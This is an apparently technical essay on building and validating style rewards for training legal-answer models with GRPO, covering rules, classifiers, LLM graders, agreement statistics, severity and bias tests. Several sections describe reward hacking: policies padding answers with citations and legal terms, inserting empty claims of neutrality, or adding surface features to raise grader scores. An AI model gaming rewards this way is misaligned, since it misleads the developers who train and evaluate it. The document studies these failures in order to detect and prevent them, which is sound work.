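LexReward applies the same five measurements to every answer. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write different checks for each question. Given a good reference answer, it wrote small Python functions that test whether a new answer shares the reference's measurable properties, such as length and formatting, and gave each function a weight. During training, a program runs these functions on each new answer and adds up their weighted results, without calling GPT-4o-mini again.

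Jiang and colleagues found that adding the style checks to the reward for content raised a small Qwen2.5 model's average score on five benchmarks of open-ended instructions from 28.3 to 31.1.

Preparing the training data, including the checks, cost $21.36. Compared with random rewards, which take no time to compute, the complete reward lengthened each training step by 0.71%, a reward model by 8.28%, and GPT-4o-mini as a grader by 6.05%. The grader's figure excludes its fees, and the task was answering chat prompts. A grader for legal answers has to process much more text. If each step had 512 answers of 4,800 tokens, the grader would process about 2.5 million tokens per step, not counting the criteria or its own explanations.

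None of these checks covers tone. Jiang and colleagues expect their content reward, which looks for keywords from the reference answer, to capture tone implicitly. This seems doubtful for neutrality, because the keyword "landlord" appears in both "the landlord" and "the heartless landlord".

Executable checks suit features that developers can define exactly in code. For a reward that grades legal writing style, these include contractions, exclamation marks and words on a slang list, or in Chinese, the particles that end casual sentences. Developers could write the checks once and use them for every question, without a reference answer.

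### How training exploits a count

Any rule that rewards more of something encourages the policy to produce more of it. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B with a reward for citations, legal terms and length. On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, the model's accuracy fell from 50.0% (chance) to 7.2%. Its average response grew from 107 to 193 words and contained over ten times as many citations and legal terms, though both had been rare before training. Most responses no longer gave an answer, and the share with a properly formatted one fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

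Accuracy fell partly because the reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, while responses were limited to 256 tokens, so many were cut off before the final line with the answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell how far the model had also learned to avoid committing itself. A higher token limit might have saved much of the accuracy, but the reward would still have encouraged padding.

LexReward is better protected against padding because it measures distance from a target, so too many conjunctions lower the score as much as too few. However, its five features ignore meaning. Shuffling the sentences of a real judgment would make the argument impossible to follow, but it would leave the first four features unchanged and barely affect the fifth. The slanted extract about the rent would also lose no points for omitting the tenant's reports.

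Ma and colleagues had warned about this kind of problem about seven months earlier in *CLASE*, which shares two authors with *LexReward*. They cautioned that a policy rewarded only for objective features might learn to produce those features without writing any better. In *LexReward*, the policy was trained on the reward model's scores, not directly on the rules, so the experiment does not show how well the rules themselves would work as a reward.

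The training raised the policy's style score from 7.32 to 8.54 on *CLASE*'s ten-point scale, but a much cruder reward, word overlap with a reference text, raised it to 8.43. Half of the score comes from counted features, so it is a weak check on whether the prose improved.

### Trained classifiers

The counted half of *CLASE* shows that a simple classifier can work well. Ma and colleagues collected examples of good and bad legal phrasing by comparing 4,000 passages from real judgments with imitations of those passages. They measured 100 linguistic features in each example, including parts of speech and sentence patterns, and fitted a logistic regression, a formula that weights the features to separate good examples from bad. The final version uses the 25 features with the largest weights. The method required no human labels.

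Two legal experts then scored 200 new imitations on seven aspects of style, including noun choice and sentence structure. The classifier's scores correlated with theirs at 0.79.

These experts judged professional legal style, which only partly overlaps with the criteria for formality and neutrality. For instance, judges and other practitioners told Ma and colleagues that models leave out conventional phrases such as "reasonable and lawful". Adding such phrases makes a text more conventional, but not more precise or fair. This is surface formality in Heylighen and Dewaele's sense, and a policy could learn to add the phrases everywhere.

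A classifier learns its standard from its training data, and that standard can be low. In *Casual as an Anchor*, Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested the formal rewrites in GYAFC, a widely used collection of informal sentences paired with formal versions. A conventional classifier labelled 91.1% of the roughly 100,000 rewrites as formal, while GPT-4o, given a strict definition of formality, labelled only 9.8% of a sample of 1,000 as formal. The people who wrote the rewrites had mostly corrected surface errors, so many of their sentences were still casual.

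Neither percentage is simply right. Yu and colleagues associate formal language with hedging, abstract nouns and the passive voice. "The landlord did not arrange a repair until 2 March" has none of these, but few lawyers would call it casual. Hedging can also make a sentence less precise, which conflicts with deep formality. If developers dislike a definition, they can change a grader's prompt in minutes, but they need new labelled examples to change a classifier.

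Written definitions seem to help people too. In the same project, Yu and colleagues' three annotators reached chance-corrected agreement above 0.7. Lahiri and Lu's two raters, who had little guidance, agreed less. But Yu and colleagues also used fewer levels, which makes agreement easier.

Wikipedia provides many examples for training neutrality classifiers, because its editors often note when they change a passage to make it more neutral. The evidence on classifiers trained this way is mixed. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) reports generally high performance and describes them as a good fit for assessing tone. *TSM-Bench* (2026) describes an English classifier trained on 150,000 pairs of sentences from before and after such edits, along with classifiers for other languages and for whole paragraphs. Their accuracy remained relatively low despite several attempts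 to improve it. Noisy labels may be one reason, since an editor can change several things at once.

Many of these classifiers work on single sentences, so a long legal answer would need hundreds of scores and a rule for combining them. Each score takes little compute, because even a reward model as large as the policy processes the text only once and does not write an explanation.

Measures trained on human writing may also work less well on a policy's output. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) tested how well different methods recognise an individual writer's style. On model-written text, performance fell by 38.3% for style embeddings, which represent a text's style as a list of numbers, and by 11.3% for prompted models. The paper tested personal style rather than formality, but every answer in GRPO is model-written, so a classifier needs testing on the policy's own answers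 before training starts.

### Prompted models

Prompted models can judge clear differences in formality about as well as people, at least in some languages. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate 30 model-written texts in each of four languages. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.803 in German and 0.768 in English, but only 0.474 in Hebrew and 0.368 in Russian. Two people's ratings of the same texts correlated at 0.814 in English and 0.615 in Hebrew. With so few texts, these figures are rough, and the true value for Russian could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.64. The study didn't include Chinese, the language of most of Hu and colleagues' cases, so a legal grader would need its own test in that language.

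A newer model can still overreact to surface features. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025), people and GPT-5 rated the formality of posts with conventional and unconventional spelling. GPT-5 rated the two kinds of post much further apart than people did, and its ratings clustered on certain numbers. A policy trained with such a grader could probably raise its score by cleaning up surface features such as spelling while its wording stayed informal.

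Subtle differences within legal prose are harder to judge. In the *CLASE* test, GPT-4o-mini's scores had a correlation of just 0.07 with the experts' scores, and Qwen2.5-72B's had a correlation of 0.24. The experts had an advantage because they compared each imitation with the real passage. When the two models also received a reference, their correlations rose to 0.32 and 0.30, still far below that of the feature-based classifier, which had no reference.

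Both models date from 2024, so a current grader may do much better. But their scores varied too little, which is worth checking for in any grader. The experts' scores had a standard deviation of 1.72 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.18 for Qwen2.5-72B. If a grader varied that little on a three-level scale, nearly every answer would get the same score and GRPO would have almost nothing to learn from.

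*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer grader, GPT-5.4-mini, on written solutions to German law exam cases. Given a reference solution, it scored ten qualities for a total of 100 points. Language and terminology counted for up to 3 points and form for up to 2, with form covering correct citations, accurate use of the facts and general care. Three reviewers, working blind, also graded each of 45 solutions, and the grader's total correlated at 0.76 with their average.

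Agreement was lowest on form and terminology. These two qualities make up only 5 of the 100 points, so the strong result for the total is almost no evidence of how well the grader judged style. On some of the ten qualities, the grader gave all 15 model-written solutions the same score, which made it impossible to calculate a correlation. Short scales may be part of the cause, since the scale for form has only three possible scores, as does the legal style grader's.

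The grader was also a poorer substitute for a human reviewer on model-written solutions. In a test of whether it could replace human reviewers, it matched or beat three of the five on solutions written by people, but none on solutions written by models. All six graders that Nagl and colleagues tested did worse on the model-written solutions. The numbers are uncertain because there were only 15 such solutions, but the result matters because a style grader scores model-written text throughout training.

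The reviewers often disagreed, and their highest and lowest totals for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average. METEOR, a simple measure of word overlap with the reference solution, had a correlation of 0.72 with the reviewers' average, almost as high as the grader's. That comparison again concerns the whole solution, and a style reward has no reference text for METEOR to use.

There is more evidence that graders judge neutrality consistently than that they judge it accurately. The models tested in *Seeing Like an AI*, which are now old, detected neutrality violations with at most 64% accuracy, where chance was 50%. With every prompt, ChatGPT 3.5 flagged too many edits as biased and Mistral-Medium flagged too few, so two graders can apply different standards to the same criteria.

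*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used newer models to rate whole articles from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor" of their subject. When its researchers removed the definition of neutrality from the prompt and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, the direction of the ratings hardly changed. They take this as a sign that their results don't depend on the prompt's exact wording. It could also mean that the models largely ignored the definition and applied a standard of neutrality learned in training. That standard may have matched the definition, which was based on Wikipedia's policy, because most models are trained on Wikipedia. Criteria written for a court are less similar to Wikipedia's, and developers should check that changing them changes the scores.

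### Matching the scorer to the part of style

No single scorer suits every part of the criteria. The table gives a reasonable first choice for each part, provided the developers test it on their own answers.

| Part of style | First choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions, slang, exclamation marks | Rules | A word list finds every listed case at almost no cost |
| Resemblance to court prose | Classifier using counted features | It agreed best with the experts in *CLASE* |
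| Unclear references | Grader | The surrounding text decides whether a reference is clear |
| Loaded or emotional wording | Grader | The same word can be an insult or a legal finding |
| Balanced content | Grader with the case file | An omission is invisible in the answer alone |

Hu and colleagues were therefore probably right to use a grader for neutrality and objectivity. Rules would score the most visible signs of formality more consistently and with less compute. Scoring resemblance to court prose is optional, because a legal answer can be formal and neutral without sounding like a judgment.

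Combining scorers helps most when they make different mistakes. In *CLASE*, the classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with expert judgments. A grader given examples of good and bad phrasing reached only 0.32, but averaging the two sets of scores raised the correlation to 0.83. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) also found that combined measures agreed strongly with human ratings of whether a rewritten text had the intended style.

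A plain average is also risky as a training reward. If the grader gives every answer in a group 0.5 while the rule's scores vary, the rule's count alone determines which answers GRPO encourages. It's safer to let rules lower a score but never raise it. A contraction on a list of penalized words could reduce the formality score from 1 to 0.5, while the grader judges everything not on the list. The rule then gives the policy no reward for piling up legal terms, only a reason to avoid the listed words.

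Running the rules first also saves money, because an answer with frequent slips gets 0 for formality without a call to the grader. The list should be short and contain only words that are out of place in any legal answer. If it included "cruel", the policy would learn to avoid a term that it must discuss under some statutes. The program should also skip quotations, because a quoted witness may have used contractions such as "didn't".

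## Measuring the grader's consistency and its agreement with people

Developers need to measure a style grader's reliability and validity before using its scores as a reward. Reliability is how consistently the grader gives the same text the same score. Validity is how well the score measures formality and neutrality, and it is usually checked by comparing the grader's scores with the judgments of people who have read the same texts. Measuring validity is tempting to skip because it requires human readers, while measuring reliability requires only compute.

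### Preparing the sample

The sample should consist of the policy's own answers, because graders can do worse on model-written text than on human writing, as Nagl and colleagues found with exam solutions. It should also cover all three levels. If 5% of legal answers deserve a 0, a random hundred will contain about five of them, too few to show how the grader handles the worst texts. Developers can have the grader score a few thousand answers once, then pick similar numbers from its 1s, 0.5s and 0s. The 1s matter as much as the rest because they contain any faults the grader missed. Some of the answers should respond to the same prompt, because GRPO only compares answers that share a prompt.

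At least three people then label every text using the grader's criteria. They should not see the grader's scores, one another's labels or the name of the model that wrote the text. When they disagree, the developers can use the median label. This is safer than giving 0.5 to every disputed text, which would fill the middle level with texts that nobody considered slightly flawed. Hu and colleagues used the equivalent of that second rule when three annotators compared pairs of reasoning traces. They named a winner only if at least two annotators preferred it, and recorded everything else as a tie. Texts that received both a 1 and a 0 are worth discussing, because they often point to a gap in the criteria.

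Finally, the grader scores each text several times with the prompt and settings planned for training. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) recommend at least three runs with response caching switched off. A cache stores earlier outputs for reuse, so a repeated request could return the first score and make the grader look perfectly consistent.

### From raw agreement to kappa

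Suppose people label 100 legal answers and the grader scores each one once, with these results:

| People's label | Grader gives 1 | Grader gives 0.5 | Grader gives 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 6 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 15 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 83 | 14 | 3 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of texts on which the two scores match, here (74 + 6 + 2)/100 = 0.82. This is only slightly higher than the 0.80 a grader would reach by giving every text a 1 without reading it.

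Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the raw agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement that would result if the people and the grader each kept their overall shares of 1s, 0.5s and 0s but handed them out at random. In the example:

$$p_e = 0.80 \times 0.83 + 0.15 \times 0.14 + 0.05 \times 0.03 = 0.6865$$

Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.6865)/(1 − 0.6865), or about 0.43. This means the grader's agreement with people is 43% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The grader that always gives a 1 has a kappa of 0. Kappa is low here because the grader gave a 1 to nine of the 20 texts that people found fault with, as the table shows. The estimate is also imprecise because it uses only 100 texts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.7.

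Plain kappa counts every mismatch equally, so giving a 1 to a text that deserves a 0 is no worse than giving it 0.5. Weighted kappa counts larger errors more heavily:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average observed error}}{\text{average error expected by chance}}$$

With linear weights, the error is the difference between the two scores. The example has 17 errors of half a point and one of a full point, which average 0.095 over the 100 texts. Random scoring with the same shares of each score would average 0.1895, so linearly weighted kappa is about 0.50. Squaring the differences raises it to 0.59, because nearly all the errors are small. The same table can yield 0.43, 0.50 or 0.59, so developers should choose the statistic before they see the results.

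Kappa also depends on the mix of labels. If people's labels were spread evenly over the three levels and the grader's error rate at each level stayed the same, raw agreement would drop to 0.58 and kappa to 0.36. Developers who include extra bad texts should therefore reweight the results to match the natural mix, or at least publish the full table.

### Statistics for more raters and finer scores

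Kappa compares two sets of labels. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters and tolerates missing labels. It compares the disagreement among labels of the same text, *Dₒ*, with the disagreement among labels drawn at random from the whole sample, *Dₑ*:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha can treat the levels as unordered or measure the distance between them, and in the example it comes to 0.43 and 0.59 respectively.

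The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores, including averages such as 0.8 that fall between the levels. It is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from real differences between texts:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{text}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The middle term in the denominator accounts for some raters being harsher or milder overall. Li and colleagues used this version of the formula to compare grading scales. Another version omits the term, so its result doesn't reflect differences in severity.

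| Statistic | When to use it | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Alongside another statistic, never alone | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters and categories without an order, such as win, tie and loss | 0.43 |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters and ordered levels, such as 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.50 (linear) |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Three or more raters, repeated gradings or missing labels | 0.43 or 0.59 |
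| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, when severity should count | 0.59 |

For a style grader, it is sensible to use alpha among the people, weighted kappa between their combined label and a single grading, and alpha across the repeated gradings. The agreement among the people is the best available standard for judging the grader, since no fixed value of any of these statistics makes a grader good enough.

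### Graders that repeat the same mistake

High reliability is easy to mistake for validity. In June 2026, Norman and colleagues published the largest comparison of reliability and validity so far, covering 21 graders from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments on three collections of paired answers. They ran 17 of the graders repeatedly and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how far each agreed with itself. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions from Zheng and colleagues' 2023 work, eight of the 17 scored above 0.95.

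Two of those eight also had a strong position bias, meaning they favoured an answer because of its place in the prompt. High self-agreement doesn't rule this out, since a grader that always chose the first answer would have perfect self-agreement. Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement of all, at 0.992, but its verdict changed in 19% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a self-agreement of 0.988 and changed its verdict in 12% of pairs. On JudgeBench, a harder collection where one answer is objectively correct, the share of changed verdicts rose to 37% for Qwen and 22% for Gemini.

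A grader that scores single texts can also have fixed biases that repeated grading will not reveal. For example, a style grader that gives a 1 to every answer containing "hereinafter" will do so on every run.

Norman and colleagues' other headline result needs more caution. They report that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every grader, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. The best grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. But if the three verdicts are equally common, as Norman and colleagues assume, chance agreement is one third. Raw agreement of 0.85 then gives a kappa of 0.78, not the 0.48 they state.

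The two figures probably cover different pairs. Norman and colleagues leave out pairs that people called a tie when they calculate raw agreement, but they mention no such exclusion for kappa. A kappa of 0.48 would fit a raw agreement of about 0.65 over all the pairs, which suggests that the graders handled ties badly. On RewardBench, where every pair has a preferred answer, the two figures are consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 had a raw agreement of 0.943, which implies a kappa of about 0.89, and the reported kappa is 0.879. Kappa is still the better main figure to report, but the size of the gap on MT-Bench does not measure how much chance inflates agreement. For a style grader, both statistics should be calculated on the same texts, including the disputed ones.

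A grader's agreement on one task was also a poor predictor of its agreement on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 graders on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. All three collections are in English and none concerns formality or neutrality, so a high rank on any of them is weak evidence that a model would grade Chinese legal style well.

### Severity

Severity is a grader's tendency to score lower or higher than a reference. Educational researchers have long measured it in human examiners, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied their methods to language models. In this audit, published in August 2026, 12 models from four providers graded 2,377 student essays, 977 in Portuguese and 1,400 in English, at least three times each.

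On the Portuguese essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient grader averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 points below them. Yet all 12 graders had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it doesn't change if a grader adds or subtracts the same amount from every score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, but its scores correlated slightly better with the human scores (0.53 against 0.51).

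The total combines five sub-scores with six levels each, and the harshest and mildest graders differed by more than one level on the average sub-score. Their gap of 219 out of 1,000 equals 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two style graders that far apart on a three-level scale would differ by one level on roughly 44% of texts.

The human scores for the Portuguese essays are a weak standard for the right severity, because they came from websites that correct practice essays and include no information about who marked each one. The range of 219 points doesn't depend on them, because Sunkavalli found the same range when measuring each grader against the average of the graders. The English essays had a better standard, since two trained people had scored each one. Their averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the graders' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Comparing 11 graders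 with two people exaggerates the contrast, but when Sunkavalli compared standard deviations, the graders' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's.

Graders' severity often differs between good and bad texts. The graders scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this is a statistical artefact, because essays that people happened to underrate are more likely to land in the weakest fifth, where even an accurate grader will tend to score above the human scores. Sunkavalli checked for this in the English essays by sorting them with one person's scores and comparing the graders' scores with another's. The pattern held in two of the four sets of essays, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

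The worked example has the same weakness. On the 20 flawed texts, the grader's mean score is 0.65 and people's is 0.375, but across all texts the means are close, at 0.90 and 0.875. Developers should therefore calculate severity separately for each level. Uniform severity cancels out in GRPO, but leniency towards only bad answers narrows the gap between their scores and those of good answers.

### What repeated grading can fix

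Averaging several gradings is an obvious way to improve a score, but it reduces only the noise, not the bias. For a single text, the expected squared error of the average of *k* gradings is:

$$\text{error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Here *b* is the difference between the grader's long-run average for the text and the correct score, and *σ²* is the variance of its individual scores.

Suppose a text deserves 0.5, and the grader gives it 1 nine times out of ten and 0.5 otherwise. The long-run average is 0.95, so *b* is 0.45. The expected squared error is 0.225 for one grading and 0.205 for the average of ten. The average of a thousand gradings would be very close to 0.95, which is still about 0.45 too high.

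Sunkavalli's results show that repeating the grading may help little. In the audit's Portuguese scores, leaving aside the differences between essays, 81% of the variance came from stable differences between graders, either in overall severity or in how they judged particular essays. The remaining 19% came from differences between runs, and repetition reduces only this part. Nine of the 12 graders needed just one grading to reach 0.80 on a measure of reproducibility where 1 is perfect, and the other three needed two. Even after three gradings were averaged, the best grader was better than a second trained person at matching a trained person's scores in only one of the four English sets.

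Much of the variation between runs came from temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Sunkavalli used 0.7 in the main test. Lowering it to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variation, depending on the grader, but barely changed how severely each one graded. No grader's average score moved by more than 9 points in 1,000. Developers may not always be able to lower the temperature, since Google (2026) deprecated the setting in its programming interface for Gemini models in July 2026.

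Where repeated grading is worthwhile, some texts need it more than others. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, divide a fixed number of gradings among texts in proportion to the variance of their scores:

$$n_i \approx B\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

*B* is the total number of gradings and *nᵢ* is the number for text *i*. If one text gets 1 and 0.5 equally often and another gets 1 nine times out of ten and 0.5 otherwise, their variances are 0.0625 and 0.0225, so 100 gradings would split into about 74 and 26. Nobody knows the variances in advance, so the method starts by grading every text equally often, then repeatedly picks the text whose average is most uncertain and grades it again.

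Saha and colleagues tried this on 1,000 chat answers with two small models as graders. With 50,000 gradings, the largest error on any answer was about the same as with 100,000 gradings divided equally among the answers. They measured error as distance from the grader's own long-run average, which they treated as the true score. The method also needed about 20 gradings per answer before it began to adapt. That could suit a fixed test sample, where developers want precise scores for borderline texts, but in training each text is new and a grader usually scores it only once or a few times.

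Extra calls may help more when each one scores a different quality, because this limits the halo effect, in which a general impression influences every score. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper graders score 125 essays again, with a separate call for each of the five qualities. The typical correlation left among the scores, after allowing for the essays' overall quality, fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This follow-up test was outside the original research plan, but it supports grading formality, neutral wording and balance in separate calls despite the cost.

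### Correcting severity with anchor texts

Developers calibrate the grader with anchor texts, which people have already scored. Unlike the anchor examples that illustrate the criteria, these texts must stay out of the grading prompt. A grader that has seen a text's correct score can repeat it, so the result wouldn't show how severely it grades.

In the simplest correction, developers have the grader score the anchors, calculate its average difference from the human scores, and subtract that difference from every later score. In Sunkavalli's follow-up tests on the Portuguese essays, the typical error without correction was 191 points. Ten anchors reduced it to 167, 30 to 162 and 100 to 160, so most of the benefit came from the first ten. A correction that also stretched or compressed the scale reduced it to 154. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse,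 at 178, because it fitted chance patterns in the small sample.

None of these corrections came close to removing the error, since they can't fix disagreement about particular texts. Sunkavalli looked at a pass mark of 600 points for one harsh grader, Amazon's Nova Lite. Before correction, 56% of all essays passed under human scoring but failed under the grader's. Subtracting the average difference cut this to 10%, but another 16% of essays now passed under the grader's scoring and failed under human scoring.

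A three-level scale needs a slightly different correction, because subtracting 0.1 from a score of 0 gives a meaningless number. Developers can instead replace each of the grader's scores with the average human score of the texts that received it. In the worked example, a 1 from the grader becomes 0.94, a 0.5 becomes 0.64 and a 0 becomes 0.17. This corrects the average, but the nine flawed texts that got a 1 still share the highest score with the 74 good ones, and only better criteria or a better grader can separate them.

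If the grader gives 0.5 to every anchor that contains even one contraction, for example, developers can rewrite the prompt's description of that level. They then need to grade the anchors again and confirm the improvement on a second set of texts, since a prompt tuned on one set will perform better on that set than on new texts.

Graders also need recalibrating after any change to the prompt. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the English criteria, the order of the graders from harshest to mildest changed considerably, although a Portuguese paraphrase barely affected it. Switching from five sub-scores to a single overall score made some graders much harsher and others milder.

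### When the model behind the grader changes

Companies regularly replace the models they offer, and a new version can grade more harshly or leniently than the old one even if its name is nearly the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays and found that severity shifted in every pair by more than chance could explain.

| Change of grader | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) |
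|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

The shifts go in both directions, even within the Sonnet family, so developers can't predict the next shift from the previous one. Agreement with people also changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had expected some updates to change severity but not agreement. The provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 during the project, so that model graded none of the English essays.

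Anchor texts can reveal such a change. Grading the same 20 anchors with the old and new versions would have detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the 19-point shift would have taken about 100 anchors. A three-level scale may require more, because a harsher version would give many texts the same score as before, such as 1 for a plainly formal answer or 0 for a rant. Anchors near the boundary between two levels should be more sensitive, and developers can find them by looking for texts whose score varies between runs.

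If the grading model is replaced in the middle of a training run, style scores may fall only because the new grader is harsher. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing a dated version of the model, where the provider offers one, or by running their own copy of an open model. A change in the software that runs the model could still affect its scores, so it is worth checking the grader occasionally with the anchors.

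### The legal style grader

Hu and colleagues did compare their grader with people, but on another task. Three annotators with legal training read pairs of reasoning traces for 500 legal questions and chose a winner or a tie for helpfulness and for factual correctness. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview judged the same pairs and matched the annotators' combined label 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.756. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.615 on Krippendorff's alpha. The grader's higher figure isn't surprising, because the combined label is steadier than any single annotator's.

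This is a good result for the task, but it also shows why raw agreement is hard to compare across tasks. The grader in the worked example has almost the same raw agreement, 0.82, but a kappa of only 0.43. Hu and colleagues' figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.34, close to what three equally common verdicts would produce. If most legal answers deserve a 1 for style, chance agreement is much higher, and a grader that matched people on 84% of texts could still miss many of the flawed ones.

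The judge of the reasoning traces also received more information than the style grader. It had the question, the correct answer and a reference trace, and it compared two texts directly. The style grader scores a single response without any of these. Hu and colleagues don't report comparing the style scores with human labels or testing whether the grader gives the same response the same score each time, so the validity and reliability of the style reward are unknown. Their results for the finished legal model don't establish either one, because the reported measures cover legal tasks and the quality of reasoning, not style.

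Filling that gap is now even harder because Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026, 11 days after announcing the date. According to Google's changelog, which still contained this entry in October, the old name now points to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A reply to Google's developer forum notice, *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, had warned that programs using the old name would fail. With the redirect, they instead keep running and receive scores from a different model, without an error to alert developers. If any of Hu and colleagues' training took place after 9 March and used this service, the newer model may have supplied some of the style scores.

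The replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is at least a strong grader of pairs. Norman and colleagues found that its self-agreement was about 0.98 on two collections, and that its verdict changed in only 2% to 4% of pairs when the answers swapped places. However, they allowed it almost no reasoning, and comparing pairs doesn't measure severity. None of Sunkavalli's 12 graders was a Gemini model.

If Hu and colleagues kept the responses from training and their style scores, people may still be able to check those scores by labeling a sample of the responses blind, without access to the old model. Developers who plan a new run with the same three descriptions would need a fresh sample, graded by the model they will use.

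## Testing the grader for bias

A grader can be perfectly consistent and still reward the wrong feature. Developers can test for this by changing only one irrelevant feature of a text and checking whether the score changes. The test needs no human labels, because both versions should get the same score.

### Changing one feature at a time

This passage comes from an answer about the withheld rent: "The tenant reported the defect on 4 and 19 January. The landlord, most regrettably, did not arrange a repair until 2 March." It should score 0.5 under Hu and colleagues' descriptions because it has one emotional aside, "most regrettably". If the answer also contained the sentence "We have carefully reviewed this analysis for neutrality," the score should still be 0.5, because the new sentence adds nothing about the case and the aside is still there.

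One passage proves little, because the score might have changed on a second grading anyway. Suppose developers add the sentence to 200 of the policy's answers, grade both versions, and get these invented results:

| Score without the claim | 1 with the claim | 0.5 with the claim | 0 with the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 3 | 0 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 38 | 1 | 60 |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 14 | 20 |

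The level changed for 31 answers, or 15.5%. To measure the noise, the developers also grade the unchanged answers a second time. If 12 of those (6%) change level, the claim accounts for roughly the remaining 9.5 percentage points. The direction of the changes is more informative, since 27 scores rose and only four fell. If the claim had no effect, a split that uneven would occur about once in 30,000 tests.

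The average score rose by only (27 − 4) × 0.5/200, or about 0.06. This understates the problem because 120 answers already scored 1 and could not rise. Of the 60 answers that scored 0.5, 21 rose to 1. In a GRPO group where most answers score 0.5, one empty sentence would give an answer about a one-in-three chance of the top score.

Developers who chose the answers by their earlier scores should grade the unedited versions again, because answers picked for low scores will tend to score higher the next time, whether or not they are edited.

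Here are some edits for the rent answer, assuming separate scores for formality, neutral wording and balance:

| Feature | Edit | Correct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Repeat the dates in another neutral sentence | None |
| Formatting | Put the dates in a bulleted list | None |
| Claimed quality | Add the sentence about reviewing for neutrality | None |
| Confidence | Write "It is clear that" before an undisputed date | None |
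| Legal content | Replace a correct notice period with a wrong one | None |
| Side | Move "most regrettably" from the landlord's delay to the tenant's refusal to pay | None |
| Emotional wording | Add "shamefully" to a neutral passage | Lower score for neutral wording |
| Omission | Delete the tenant's two reports | Lower score for balance |

The last two edits are controls that should change the score. Without them, a grader that gave every text a 1 would pass every test.

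The rest of the text is easiest to keep fixed when a program inserts the edit. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of surface cue on answers to 4,500 questions. Four were inserted from templates, which left the answer unchanged. A language model made the other edits, and for the two kinds that rewrote prose, people checked that the quality had stayed the same. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) used 500 cases for each bias. For biases other than length, it excluded pairs in which the rejected answer was more than twice as long as the preferred one. A style test should set a much stricter limit on length differences, because most of the edits above add only a few words.

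### Length and formatting

Length could affect a style score in two ways. Models learn partly from human preferences, and people often choose the longer of two answers, so a grader may treat length as a sign of quality. Padding can also make the same outburst look more "minor", since the legal criteria don't define that word relative to the length of the response.

The evidence for length bias has weakened. Norman and colleagues tested 21 graders, and for every one the correlation between its verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011. These values are almost suspiciously small, because chance alone would typically shift each correlation by about 0.02 if the calculation used all 2,391 chat pairs. The graders also compared pairs, used a single prompt and had their reasoning switched off. Norman and colleagues warn against assuming that the bias has disappeared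 elsewhere.

*MTalk-Bench* (2025) found a clear preference for length in spoken dialogue, at 17.3% for graders and 12.9% for people, so people share most of the graders' preference. Xu, Li and colleagues' test is closer to style grading because each grader scored one text at a time, from 1 to 10. Adding a few explanatory or transitional phrases raised scores from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, by about 0.16 points on average.

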